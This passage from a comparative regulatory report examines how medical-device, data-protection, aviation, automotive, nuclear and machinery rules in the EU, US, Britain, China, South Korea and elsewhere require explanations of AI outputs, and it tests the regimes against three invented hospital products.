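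This idea of explanation differs somewhat from the Canadian one. A heat map can show that a network relied on the edge of a lung nodule. The Chinese reviewers would also want to know whether relying on the edge makes medical sense, for instance because irregular edges are a recognised sign of cancer. The check is useful because a model that relies on a scanner's label instead of the patient's lung would probably fail it. But it could also count against a model that relies on a real sign of disease that doctors don't yet know about.

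Most of the information goes to the reviewer, in a report on the algorithm's risks, data, training and testing. Doctors get a shorter account in the instructions for use, with performance results, a summary of the training and any limits or warnings that follow from the analysis. The guideline doesn't give them a right to the reasons for an individual patient's result.

In China, a company that can't explain its model can still win approval, but it will need to do more analysis and may have to accept tighter limits on use. Novel software that helps doctors reach a diagnosis usually falls into class III, the highest class, which requires the most clinical evidence. China therefore relies mostly on premarket review, and explanation is one of the things reviewers look at.

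### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to AI in general. Under Article 34, a company that offers high-impact AI must draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. The company must do this "within technically feasible limits", in the English wording given in Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) summarises the duty as providing a "meaningful explanation".

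This requirement is more direct than Article 13 of the EU's AI Act because it refers to explaining results and the criteria behind them, so a company couldn't easily comply by publishing only its error rates. But it calls for a plan, and a general description of the criteria might be enough, without reasons for each patient's score.

Most of what becomes public is also general. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), companies must post the key elements of their explanation plan at their premises or on their website, but may leave out trade secrets. They must also keep documents on their safety measures for five years, which could help an investigator after a patient is harmed.

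The Act is less clear about who should receive an explanation of a particular result. Its duties fall on businesses that develop AI or use it to provide products and services. Shin & Kim note that the Act excludes users, meaning those who receive such products or services. A hospital that buys a scan-reading program would probably be a user, so it would have no duty under Article 34 to explain anything to its patients. Article 3 sets out a principle that people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation, as far as technically and reasonably possible, but the Act attaches no penalty to that principle.

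If a company can't explain its system, the outcome depends on what counts as feasible. A company can run SHAP on nearly any model, so it might struggle to argue that no explanation is possible. It could more plausibly argue that no faithful explanation is possible. If that argument succeeded, the legal limit would excuse the models whose explanations are hardest to trust, while a company that supplied a poor explanation would seem to comply.

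The science ministry can order a company to correct a breach, and a company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. But the ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year. Shin & Kim report that during this period officials will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life.

The Act treats an AI system as high-impact only if it can seriously affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights and belongs to a listed area. The listed areas include the development and use of medical devices, according to the English list in the journal Pháp luật và Phát triển, but a medical device must also meet the first condition. The lawyer Lee (2026) writes in *AI 기본법 시행 이후 헬스케어 기업의 전략적 변곡점* that the government reads the definition flexibly in healthcare and regulates diagnostic aids lightly if a doctor or pharmacist has to review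 the output.

Even a high-impact device may not face a separate check in South Korea. In November 2025, Asia Business Daily reported on a draft decree that would exempt companies from obligations they had already fulfilled under another law. Its medical example was a device that met the safety and reliability standards of the Digital Medical Products Act, which has applied since January 2025. The device regulator revised its review guideline for AI devices in May 2025 (Shin & Kim, *식약처, 디지털의료기기 관련 가이드라인 6종 제개정*, 2025).

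How far the duty to explain applies to devices depends on how officials read the words "the same obligations". If the device rules never required a company to explain its results, the company hasn't fulfilled that obligation, and Article 34 should still apply. But if officials treat device approval as satisfying all the Act's obligations, the Act's most distinctive requirement will have little effect in medicine. The second reading looks more likely, and it fits the government's aim of reducing duplicate regulation.

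Lee warns companies not to take too much comfort from this. If a patient were harmed, she expects a court to ask whether the software gave clinicians evidence and explanations they could reasonably review, not just whether a doctor had approved the output. If a company had avoided the high-impact rules by adding a doctor's sign-off, a rushed, mechanical sign-off might count against it. This is a lawyer's prediction, not a ruling, but it gives companies a reason to explain outputs even if the ministry never asks about them.

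### Japan, Australia, Singapore, India and Brazil

Japan's device law requires medical software to meet standards of quality, efficacy and safety. It has no general duty to explain outputs, so a company can get approval for an unexplainable model. Under a 2018 health ministry notice, doctors who use AI in diagnosis or treatment make the final decision and are responsible for it, but they have no matching right to learn why the software produced its output. The AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, includes transparency among its principles but has no penalties.

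Australia's device regulations set binding "essential principles" on safety, performance and the information that comes with a device. The regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, expects companies to be able to describe their models and data to it, while users get instructions and warnings. As in the United States, some decision support software for professionals is exempt from registration. The Australian exemption depends on whether the software is meant to replace a professional's clinical judgement. It has no equivalent of FDA's fourth criterion, so a company gains less from explaining its software's recommendations.

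Singapore's 2021 guidelines for AI in healthcare explicitly mention explainability. The health ministry and the device regulator issued them with the public health system's technology agency. They describe good practice for developers and the hospitals that use their products, but only the medical device rules are binding. Under those rules, the regulator examines the model, its data and its test results. It doesn't reject an application solely because the applicant can't explain individual outputs.

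India has regulated medical software as a device since 2020, under rules that focus on safety and performance. In 2023, the Indian Council of Medical Research published ethical guidelines for AI in healthcare that include explainability as part of trustworthiness. The guidelines are for developers, researchers, clinicians and others, and don't determine whether a product may be sold. The device regulator released draft guidance on medical software in October 2025, which also wouldn't be binding.

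Brazil's health regulator, Anvisa, has had a binding resolution on software devices since 2022. It covers registration, documentation and labelling, so the regulator and the user receive information about the product but not the reasons for each output. Patients may be able to get more information under Brazil's data protection law.

### Patients' rights to an explanation

Five of these jurisdictions have data protection laws that let people ask for an explanation of automated decisions. Hospitals and insurers must provide the explanation, whether or not the software is a medical device.

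| Jurisdiction | Provision | When the right applies | What the patient can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 22A to 22D | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and the logic involved, and human review |
| Quebec | Privacy laws, as amended by Law 25 | A decision based exclusively on automated processing | The data used, the reasons, and the main factors and parameters |
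| China | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | An automated decision with a major effect on the person's rights and interests | An explanation, and the right to refuse a decision made only by automated means |
| South Korea | Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | A fully automated decision | An explanation, and the right to refuse if the effect is significant, with exceptions |
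| Brazil | General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | A decision based solely on automated processing that affects the person's interests | The criteria and procedures used, subject to trade secrets, and a review |

Quebec's wording is the most useful to a patient because it expressly covers the reasons for a decision as well as the factors behind it. A clinic that let software reject a referral would have to identify what counted against the patient. But in Quebec, as in Britain, South Korea and Brazil, the right does not apply if a doctor actually makes the decision.

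China's law may reach further. Article 24 gives people the right to refuse decisions made solely by automated means, but it doesn't repeat the "solely" condition for the right to an explanation. A patient might therefore be entitled to an explanation even if a doctor approved the decision. The hospital would reply that the doctor made the decision. China's 2022 rules on online care support that argument, since they forbid AI to substitute for doctors or generate prescriptions automatically.

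Britain rewrote its provisions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. The new articles replace Article 22's general restriction and allow most significant automated decisions, as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The rules loosened less for medicine, because stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use health data.

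The Act also defines an automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. A doctor's routine sign-off probably wouldn't count as meaningful involvement, though proving that the sign-off was merely routine would be as hard as under EU law.

British patients can still ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", but they can't count on the CJEU's generous reading of those words. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments came after the end of 2020, so British courts may take them into account but don't have to follow them. In 2020, the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, went further than the statute by advising organisations to use black-box models only after thoroughly considering the risks, and only with additional tools that explain the results well enough for the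 setting. A hospital wouldn't break the law merely by ignoring this advice.

Japan, Australia, Singapore and India have no comparable right in their general data protection laws. Australia comes closest. From 10 December 2026, organisations there must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make, and the kinds of personal information the programs use. These descriptions are general, so patients can't use them to find out why a program gave their case a low priority.

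Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would go beyond all of these rights. The version the Senate approved in December 2024 gives people affected by high-risk AI a right to an explanation of its decisions, recommendations or predictions. The high-risk list includes software that helps with diagnosis and medical procedures when it poses a relevant risk to a person's physical or mental integrity. Because the right covers recommendations, it would still apply when a doctor is involved, and a patient could ask why software had classified their scan as normal. The bill also protects trade secrets, which might limit the answer. The Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee on the bill in 2025 but had not voted by the start of 2026, and any changes it makes would have to go back to the Senate.

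## What do aviation, road and nuclear regulators require?

The EU's aviation regulator describes the explanations it expects in more detail than any medical regulator does, but its recommendations aren't yet binding. The UN rules on automated driving require very little explanation and rely on safety arguments, tests and recorded data. Nuclear regulators treat explainability as one consideration among many. EU machinery law explicitly requires some self-learning machines to inform operators what the machine is about to do and why.

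### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in the EU. Its concept paper on machine learning, reissued in March 2024, lists objectives for companies that want approval for an AI system. The paper isn't binding, though EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects. Nineteen of the objectives concern explainability, which EASA defines as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how the AI produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". The definition the FDA and its partners use for medical devices doesn't mention timing.

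EASA separates two groups of people who need explanations. Engineers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators want a detailed view of how the model works. Pilots and air traffic controllers want explanations they can use on the job.

For the technical group, the company should work out who needs an explanation and for what purpose, then choose suitable methods. The explanations should at least clarify how inputs lead to outputs, reveal any remaining bias and help rule out unintended behaviour. EASA gives heat maps and local approximations (the idea behind LIME) as examples, but doesn't accept them in place of testing. It considers explainability impractical until the company has shown that it trained the model on the right data and that the model performs well on new data.

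Several of the objectives are about monitoring. The system should give a confidence level for each output and check that its inputs stay within the conditions its designers planned for. For example, a network that finds the runway in camera images and was trained only on daylight scenes should detect that dusk has fallen and warn the crew. The warning doesn't explain why the network placed the runway where it did, but it is probably more useful to a pilot on approach than an explanation would be.

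The company should decide for each output whether pilots and controllers need an explanation. Any explanation should let the user judge whether the AI's decision is appropriate. For example, if the AI recommends diverting to another airport, EASA suggests that the explanation include the goal, the source of the weather data, the weight given to each factor and any trade-off between cost and risk. The pilot should also be able to ask for more detail.

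In one objective, EXP-17, EASA asks the company to ensure the "validity" of each explanation. This could amount to a faithfulness requirement, and it is more direct than anything in Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act. But the objective is a single sentence, and EASA suggests no way of meeting it, although it does for most of the neighbouring objectives. A company therefore has no indication of which test a heat map would have to pass.

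EASA also suggests that users who trust the system may accept shorter explanations, which is debatable. Shorter explanations save time in a busy cockpit, but pilots who trust the system too much most need a reason to doubt it. In another objective, EASA tells companies to avoid creating over-reliance, but it leaves them to reconcile this with its advice on shorter explanations.

### How the need for explanation changes with automation

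EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. Users need more explanation as a system's authority increases, but this need ends when the system operates without a user.

| Level | Example | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Highlights nearby aircraft on a cockpit display | Nothing beyond existing cockpit design rules |
| 1B | Recommends the best airport for a diversion | Enough to support the pilot's own decision |
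| 2A | Configures the aircraft for landing, with the pilot overseeing | Enough to cooperate, with feedback on what the AI has decided or done |
| 2B | Acts as a virtual co-pilot for a single human pilot | Enough to discuss and revise a shared plan |
| 3A | Flies several drones while one person on the ground supervises | Enough to decide whether to override |
| 3B | Flies with no human involvement | None |

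Engineers and investigators need explanations at every level of autonomy, and how much explanation they need depends mainly on how serious a failure could be. A fully autonomous aircraft would therefore not have to provide explanations to anyone in flight, but investigators would still need to be able to examine its decisions afterwards. The FDA took a similar approach to IDx-DR, the autonomous eye-screening software.

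EASA will initially reject some AI for aircraft, however good its explanations are. Aviation engineers grade components by how bad a failure would be, and EASA won't yet accept models trained on labelled data in the top two grades, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It cites limited operating experience and a lack of accepted ways to meet the hardest objectives. EU medical device law has no such limit, even for class III software, whose errors could kill a patient.

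### Explaining before and after the emergency

EASA wants crews to be told before the AI takes an action that will affect the flight. For example, pilots should know before it lowers the undercarriage, because this changes how the aircraft flies and could startle them. In a time-critical situation, though, EASA sees no need for or benefit from a real-time explanation, so it moves the explanation to another time. FDA starts from much the same premise about urgent decisions but concludes that it should regulate the software as a device.

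Some of the explanation comes before the flight, in training. Pilots who have learned how the AI behaves can work out for themselves why it did something, which EASA calls "latent explainability". The rest comes after the flight, from recorded data. Recording should start automatically and capture enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and to identify when communication between the AI and the crew broke down, which may mean recording voices or images. On an aircraft, the data should be stored in a crashworthy memory that can keep them for long periods without power.

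EASA gives these records three uses. Airlines can monitor whether crews use the system safely, manufacturers can watch for gradual changes in the inputs that might make the model less accurate, and official investigators can reconstruct an accident. Only accident reconstruction needs a crash-protected recorder.

EASA plans to forbid safety-related systems from learning while in service, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. One practical benefit is that this would help accident investigators. A record of inputs and outputs doesn't explain anything by itself, but if the model hasn't changed since the accident, investigators can run it again on the recorded inputs and alter them one at a time to see what made the difference.

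### From recommendations to aviation rules

Civil aviation has been in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I from the start, so Articles 13 and 14 don't apply to aircraft directly. Instead, Article 108 requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules. In response, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) on 10 November 2025. EASA says they are also meant to allow AI to be used later in areas of aviation that Article 108 doesn't cover.

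Explainability is one element of the proposal, alongside technical robustness and human oversight. EASA told Halldale that a second proposal would connect this general framework to existing aviation rules. Until then, manufacturers can't tell from the specifications exactly what a given cockpit system will need. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position than EASA. It considers black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses and wants humans to remain the only decision-makers, which would rule out most of the levels above 1B.

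In June 2026, EASA (2026) addressed those higher levels in a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds advanced automation with a remote user or no user. It took comments until 12 August. According to a blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft keeps the split between operational and development explainability and introduces "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring in place of a human. Such a system would presumably need signals it can process rather than explanations in prose or pictures.

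Aviation provides some evidence, relevant to the dispute over moving medical devices to Section B, that a sector can leave the AI Act's main regime and still end up with explainability requirements, perhaps better ones. But EASA certifies aircraft itself, and it published its first AI roadmap in 2020, before the Commission had proposed the AI Act. The EU has no comparable single regulator for medical devices that could draft replacement requirements.

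In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also proposes that AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. This resembles the US exemption for clinical decision support but is stricter, because the US exemption doesn't depend on whether a doctor checks the output. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough.

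The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no counterpart to EASA's 19 objectives. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing approval methods, starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, a warning that would presumably apply to EASA's example of a virtual co-pilot that argues its case.

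US law already has a binding requirement that partly overlaps with explainability. Section 25.1302 of the FAA's regulations requires cockpit equipment in large aeroplanes to behave predictably and unambiguously where it matters to the crew, and to let them intervene. EASA's certification rules have an equivalent. Predictability is different from explainability, since a pilot can learn exactly when an autopilot will disconnect without knowing anything about its code. For a neural network, predictability may be harder to achieve than explainability, because small changes in the input can produce unexpected outputs.

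### Road vehicles: the safety case

Since January 2021, UN Regulation No. 157 has covered cars that steer themselves in a motorway lane. The EU, Britain and Japan are among the jurisdictions that apply it. The driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over when the car signals. After the signal, the driver normally has at least 10 seconds before the car begins to bring itself to a stop. The regulation requires the signal to be clear but does not require an explanation of the software's errors.

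The manufacturer must explain the system to the approval authority by describing its functions and control strategies, analysing the hazards and showing that the design is free of unreasonable risk. The authority then tests the car. For some collision scenarios, the benchmark is whether a competent and careful human driver could have avoided the crash.

Draft UN rules would cover automated driving beyond motorways. They combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with tests, in-service monitoring and a safety case. The UN's working party on automated vehicles approved the drafts in January 2026 and sent them to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, for a vote in June. New UN regulations have a notice period, so the version for countries that use UN type approval could not take effect before 2027, and Regulation 157 remained the main binding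 text throughout 2026.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The manufacturer might claim that its car avoids stationary vehicles at least as well as a careful driver. It would break this into smaller claims, for example that the sensors detect such vehicles early enough in rain and that the brakes respond in time. It would then support each claim with simulations, track tests or road data. Heat maps could serve as evidence that the network recognises the vehicle itself rather than the warning triangle behind it. But they would be one piece of evidence among many, and the argument could succeed without them.

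The main weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want a particular answer. Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. A safety case can therefore reassure people falsely, as a misleading explanation can, though an outside assessor can at least demand the evidence behind each claim.

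### What a crash recorder can and can't explain

Regulation 157 also requires a limited data recorder, which logs when the system switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over and why (for example, a planned exit or a system failure), and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. A separate event data recorder captures speed and braking in the seconds around a crash. These records can show whether the driver or the software was in control, but they contain no camera images, so they may not show why the software failed to brake.

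More detailed records can help investigators explain why an automated system failed. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found from the car's data that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, and each change disrupted its prediction of where she was going. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

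An on-screen explanation would almost certainly not have saved Herzberg, because the safety driver was looking at a phone and had under six seconds to react. The recording let investigators identify a design fault that other developers could check for. But Uber had recorded these data for its own development, and investigators would have learned far less from a recorder that met only the minimum in Regulation 157.

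In the United States, manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal standards instead of seeking approval under the UN system. Since 2021, the road safety regulator has also ordered them to report certain crashes involving automated driving. These reports can reveal a pattern of failures, but the order doesn't require manufacturers to explain any particular decision by the software.

### Nuclear power: designing for the AI to fail

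In September 2024, the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper creates no requirements, but it recommends scaling precautions to how serious the consequences would be if the AI failed and how much autonomy it has. EASA's scheme uses nearly the same two factors.

The three regulators recognise that people may struggle to trace how an AI system reached an output, but they prescribe no explainability method and don't treat an explanation as proof of safety. They put more weight on designing the surrounding plant so that conventional systems keep the consequences acceptable if the AI is wrong. For example, if an AI system monitors a cooling pump's vibrations and advises engineers when to service it, an explanation could help them decide whether to open the pump this week. If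 the advice is wrong, the plant still has its ordinary alarms and backup pump.

Nuclear regulators avoid relying on human judgement for fast-moving faults. Under the British regulator's assessment principles, safety systems should start automatically, without human action, for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. On this view, an operator under stress cannot reliably diagnose a reactor in half an hour, even with an explanation.

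British nuclear sites must also have safety cases as a condition of their licences. When a safety system depends on software, the regulator looks for evidence of high-quality development and for independent checks of the finished product. Evidence of high-quality development would be hard to provide for a neural network, because nobody wrote its rules from a specification that an inspector could trace. Better explanations might supply some of this evidence, but they would have to satisfy a specialist inspector with months to study them.

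### Machinery: what the machine will do, and why

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 to products such as industrial robots. Under Annex III, machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying autonomy must, where relevant, communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including what they will do and why.

This duty goes further than Article 13 of the AI Act because it concerns individual actions, but it is easier to meet than a duty to explain a diagnosis. A robot arm could show "stopping: person in work area", and the worker could see at once whether that is true. The regulation also requires that software-based safety systems allow data on their safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must be able to show these data to the authorities for a year.

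The 2026 amendments to the AI Act put machinery in Section B alongside aviation. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers in the original law. Until then, the duty to communicate planned actions is the closest thing to an explainability requirement for these machines.

### Why medicine is different

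Pilots qualify on a particular type of aircraft and practise handling its failures in a simulator, so manufacturers can put much of the explanation into training. A doctor's licence isn't tied to particular software, so a locum on a night shift may first encounter a sepsis-warning program when it raises an alarm, with no prior understanding of how it works. Hospitals could copy aviation by training staff on each program, but they would have to repeat the training whenever the software or the staff changed.

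Many doctors have more time than a driver or a pilot in an emergency. A team deciding on cancer surgery may have several days, although an anaesthetist may have only seconds to respond to a predicted drop in blood pressure. An explanation given at the time of the decision therefore has a better chance of being useful in much of medicine than in a car. The case for relying on training and recordings instead is strongest for alarms.

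Recording also works less well in medicine, because much of the harm goes unnoticed. An aircraft crash is obvious, but if software misses a small tumour, the patient may find out two years later or die without anyone connecting the death to the scan. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but Article 26 allows deployers to delete the logs after six months unless another law provides otherwise. The logs could therefore be deleted long before anyone suspects an error.

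## How would the same product fare under each regime?

The EU, the US, Britain, South Korea and China all regulate software that finds nodules on chest X-rays as a medical device, but none currently has a clear requirement for the maker to tell a radiologist why the software marked a particular spot. The rules differ much more for software that recommends an antibiotic. The US normally doesn't review such software but expects it to come with a good deal of explanation for each recommendation. The EU requires an outside assessment but, for now, doesn't require the software to give reasons for what it recommends.

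This section compares the regimes using three invented products: the nodule finder, the antibiotic recommender, and an alert that a ward patient will deteriorate within hours. Each uses a machine-learning model and is sold to hospitals by a company, and a clinician makes the final decision. Because a clinician decides, patients would mostly have no right to an explanation under data protection law.

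### The nodule finder

In the US, the nodule finder is a device because it analyses a medical image, regardless of what the company explains. The company must provide adequate instructions and evidence that the product is accurate, but it doesn't have to give reasons for the product's marks. FDA might not enforce the device rules against software that worked from the radiologist's written findings instead of the image, even if it used clinical guidelines to propose a specific diagnosis.

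China puts the same product in a higher class. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* that China's regulator places AI software for assisted diagnosis or detection in class III, the highest, whereas most US radiology products reach the market by showing equivalence to an earlier device. China also has a separate review guideline for software that detects lung nodules on CT scans.

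In the EU, the product is at least class IIa, so Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act should apply from August 2028. The company could fairly argue that a marked location and error rates are enough to satisfy them. A missed nodule is harder to deal with because there is no mark to explain.

### The antibiotic recommender

FDA gives the example of software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against this software if only one option is clinically appropriate and doctors can review the basis for the recommendation. If the software also analyses spectroscopy data (measurements of how a sample interacts with light) to diagnose bacterial infections, FDA intends to oversee it.

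The company should be careful about relying on this example. Often several antibiotics are reasonable, and software that recommends only one of them then falls outside FDA's enforcement policy. A ranked list would be safer because it can meet the statutory criteria themselves. Urgency could also be a problem, since urgent advice doesn't qualify for the exemption and a patient in septic shock needs antibiotics within about an hour. FDA's example doesn't specify how ill the patient is, but the company would probably have to limit the product to less urgent infections.

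China may also leave this product unregulated, but for a different reason. Its 2021 classification guideline, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, covers AI that works on "medical device data". Symptoms, past admissions and past prescriptions don't come from devices, so software that uses only these is probably not a medical device. Adding spectroscopy would probably make it one, as in the US. But the Chinese exclusion doesn't depend on whether the doctor can review anything, so even a complete black box could be excluded.

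The EU looks at the software's purpose instead, so the recommender is at least class IIa, and a wrong antibiotic for a serious infection could justify a higher class. British law also covers the product but probably puts it in class I, where the company checks its own compliance. South Korea probably also regulates it as a device.

### The deterioration alert

All five regimes would almost certainly regulate the alert. FDA's closest example is software that analyses hourly heart rate and blood oxygen readings and notifies a professional when a patient shows signs of deterioration. This software is a device because hourly readings count as a pattern, and the urgency of its alerts alone would also make it one. EU law puts software that monitors vital signs in at least class IIb if changes in those signs could mean immediate danger to the patient.

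The EU and the US differ most over explanations for this product. A nurse can't check a prediction the way a radiologist checks a marked spot, because the patient may still look well. A notified body therefore has a stronger case under Article 14 for asking which readings triggered the alert than for asking why the nodule finder marked a spot. In the US, the alert's urgency puts it under FDA review, which doesn't require the company to give reasons for an alert.

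| Regime | Nodule finder | Antibiotic recommender | Deterioration alert | What to explain, to whom and when | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, class IIb or higher | From August 2028, to the hospital and its clinicians: how to interpret outputs, in the instructions and during use; possibly reasons for single outputs | Loss of market access; from 2028, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
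| US | Device | No enforcement if doctors can review the basis; device if it analyses spectroscopy data | Device | Antibiotic: to the doctor, the basis for each recommendation when it appears. Others: to the clinician, safe use, in the labelling | Antibiotic: regulation as a device. Others: seizure or a court order for unlawful sale |
| Britain | Device, probably class I or IIa | Device, probably class I | Device, probably class IIa or IIb | To the user, in the instructions: purpose and warnings, but no reasons | Recall or prosecution |
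| South Korea | Device | Probably a device | Device | If "high-impact" and not exempt through device approval: results and main criteria, as far as feasible, under a plan with published key points | Correction order, then a fine of up to 30 million won |
| China | Device, class III | Probably not a device | Device, probably class III | To the reviewer, before sale: how the algorithm works and relates to medical knowledge. To the clinician, in the instructions: performance and limits | Refusal of approval; for unapproved sale, confiscation and fines of up to 30 times the goods' value |

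A company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion could in theory be fined €30 million under the AI Act for inadequate explanations, well over a thousand times the South Korean maximum. In the US, Britain and China, the heaviest penalties are for selling a device unlawfully, and a company with proper authorisation faces little risk of a penalty for giving no reasons.

### Why the results differ

Only the EU and South Korea legally require companies to make outputs interpretable or to explain them, and both requirements are heavily qualified. China sets out its expectations in a guideline. The US criterion is in a statute, but a company that doesn't meet it only loses an exemption.

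This affects what companies gain by explaining their products' outputs. In the EU, the ability to interpret outputs will be a condition of sale, so a company has reason to explain only as much as the notified body requires. In the US, a good explanation could spare the antibiotic company a premarket review but would not do the same for the alert company, so American doctors may get fuller explanations for less urgent advice.

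Most of the required information describes the system as a whole, so the company can write it once. FDA also recommends that exempt software let doctors see "how the logic was applied for the patient". For the antibiotic recommender, that might mean showing that last month's course of amoxicillin counted against prescribing it again, and that the record contained no allergy information.

Information about the software's output usually goes to the clinician or the hospital, but in China the reviewer gets most of the detail. None of the five sets of device rules requires that patients be told the reasons for an output. A patient who wants to know why the software chose a particular antibiotic has to ask the doctor, and only a doctor at a US hospital might know.

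### Does the EU mandate explainable AI while the US does not?

Many summaries of the law give roughly this impression. For example, RAPS's *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (2026) lists "providing explanations for AI-driven outputs" among the requirements of the AI Act's chapter on transparency. That chapter consists of Article 50, which is about telling people that they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated content, and doesn't require anyone to explain a diagnosis.

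The claim is partly right about the nodule finder and the alert, because from 2028 EU law should require outputs that clinicians can interpret, whether or not the system gives reasons, and US law won't. For the antibiotic recommender, the opposite is closer to the truth.

It could become wrong for all three products if EU legislators adopt the pending plan to exempt devices from most of the AI Act. When members of the European Parliament considered a similar move in March, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would keep the high-risk label without "meaningful high-risk obligations". MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* replies that the move wouldn't reduce oversight. It gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The software's maker must already demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale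 and manage its safety throughout its life.

However, that example includes nothing that would help a pathologist interpret a result. Unless the device rules add replacement requirements, the nodule finder's maker would have to explain little more to EU radiologists than to British ones.

### Are the regimes converging?

Regulators' vocabulary is certainly converging, largely because of the shared international principles. It is harder to measure whether the rules themselves are converging, and the comparative studies help only a little.

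Zhang and colleagues searched for official documents on AI devices from 2015 to 2025 in the US, the EU, China, Japan and South Korea, and also reviewed the academic literature. They found that all five had developed policies for AI devices but had not fully harmonised them. However, their comparison mixes laws, guidance and pilot programmes, so it doesn't show which requirements are legally binding. It lists "algorithm interpretability requirements" only for Japan, even though Japanese device law has no general requirement to explain an output.

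Han and Ceross (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Jurisdictional Transfer of Medical Device Risk Concepts with Explainable AI*, tried to measure how much the US, China and the EU overlap in their ideas of device risk. They took 141,942 device records from the three jurisdictions and picked seven factors behind the EU's risk classes, such as whether a device is implantable, invasive or sterile. They trained models to predict each device's risk class from its text description, with and without these factors. If the three regimes shared an idea of risk, the EU factors should improve the predictions for American and Chinese devices too.

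The factors barely improved accuracy, which Han and Ceross measured with the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly included devices. When they extracted the factors by the same keyword method everywhere, the score rose by 0.003 for the US and 0.004 for China. With methods tailored to each country's records, it rose by 0.006 for the US and 0.024 for China. Factors based on the American and Chinese systems helped even less elsewhere.

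This is weaker evidence against convergence than it looks, because the uniform test also produced a gain of only 0.006 for the EU, where these factors help determine the class by law. Since the test hardly detects the EU's logic in EU data, it can't show that the logic is missing elsewhere. The likely reason is poor records, as EU product descriptions averaged just 36 characters. The tailored methods showed a much larger effect in the EU, but that result was circular because Han and Ceross had derived the EU factors partly from the classification rule itself.

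The result for the lowest risk class is more convincing. A model trained only on American and Chinese devices put 97.9% of the EU's class I devices in class II. Han and Ceross think the most likely reason is that the EU puts a device in class I when no rule places it higher, while the US and China assign devices to class I by product code or catalogue entry. They did find that all three regimes associate implantable devices with the highest class. None of this tests explanation duties, though, and whether a device is sterile or implantable has little to do with software that reads X-rays.

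Recent policy changes don't show steady convergence either. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026 FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, which it had adopted from the international regulators' forum. The decision support guidance that FDA reissued three weeks later still listed the withdrawn document as an existing policy.

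Lawyers disagree about how far the US has loosened its rules. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products onto the market without review, while Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift. Judging by the three products, both seem right. The antibiotic recommender benefits, because under FDA's 2022 guidance, giving a single recommendation would have been a reason to regulate it. The nodule finder and the alert are still devices, as they were before.

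Regulators may be moving towards fewer AI-specific duties in medicine. The US is ending its disclosure rule for predictive tools in health records, the EU may exempt devices from Articles 13 and 14, and South Korea may accept device approval in place of its new duty to explain. But these are separate decisions with different legal effects, and the EU and South Korean ones are still uncertain.

### Building one product for every market

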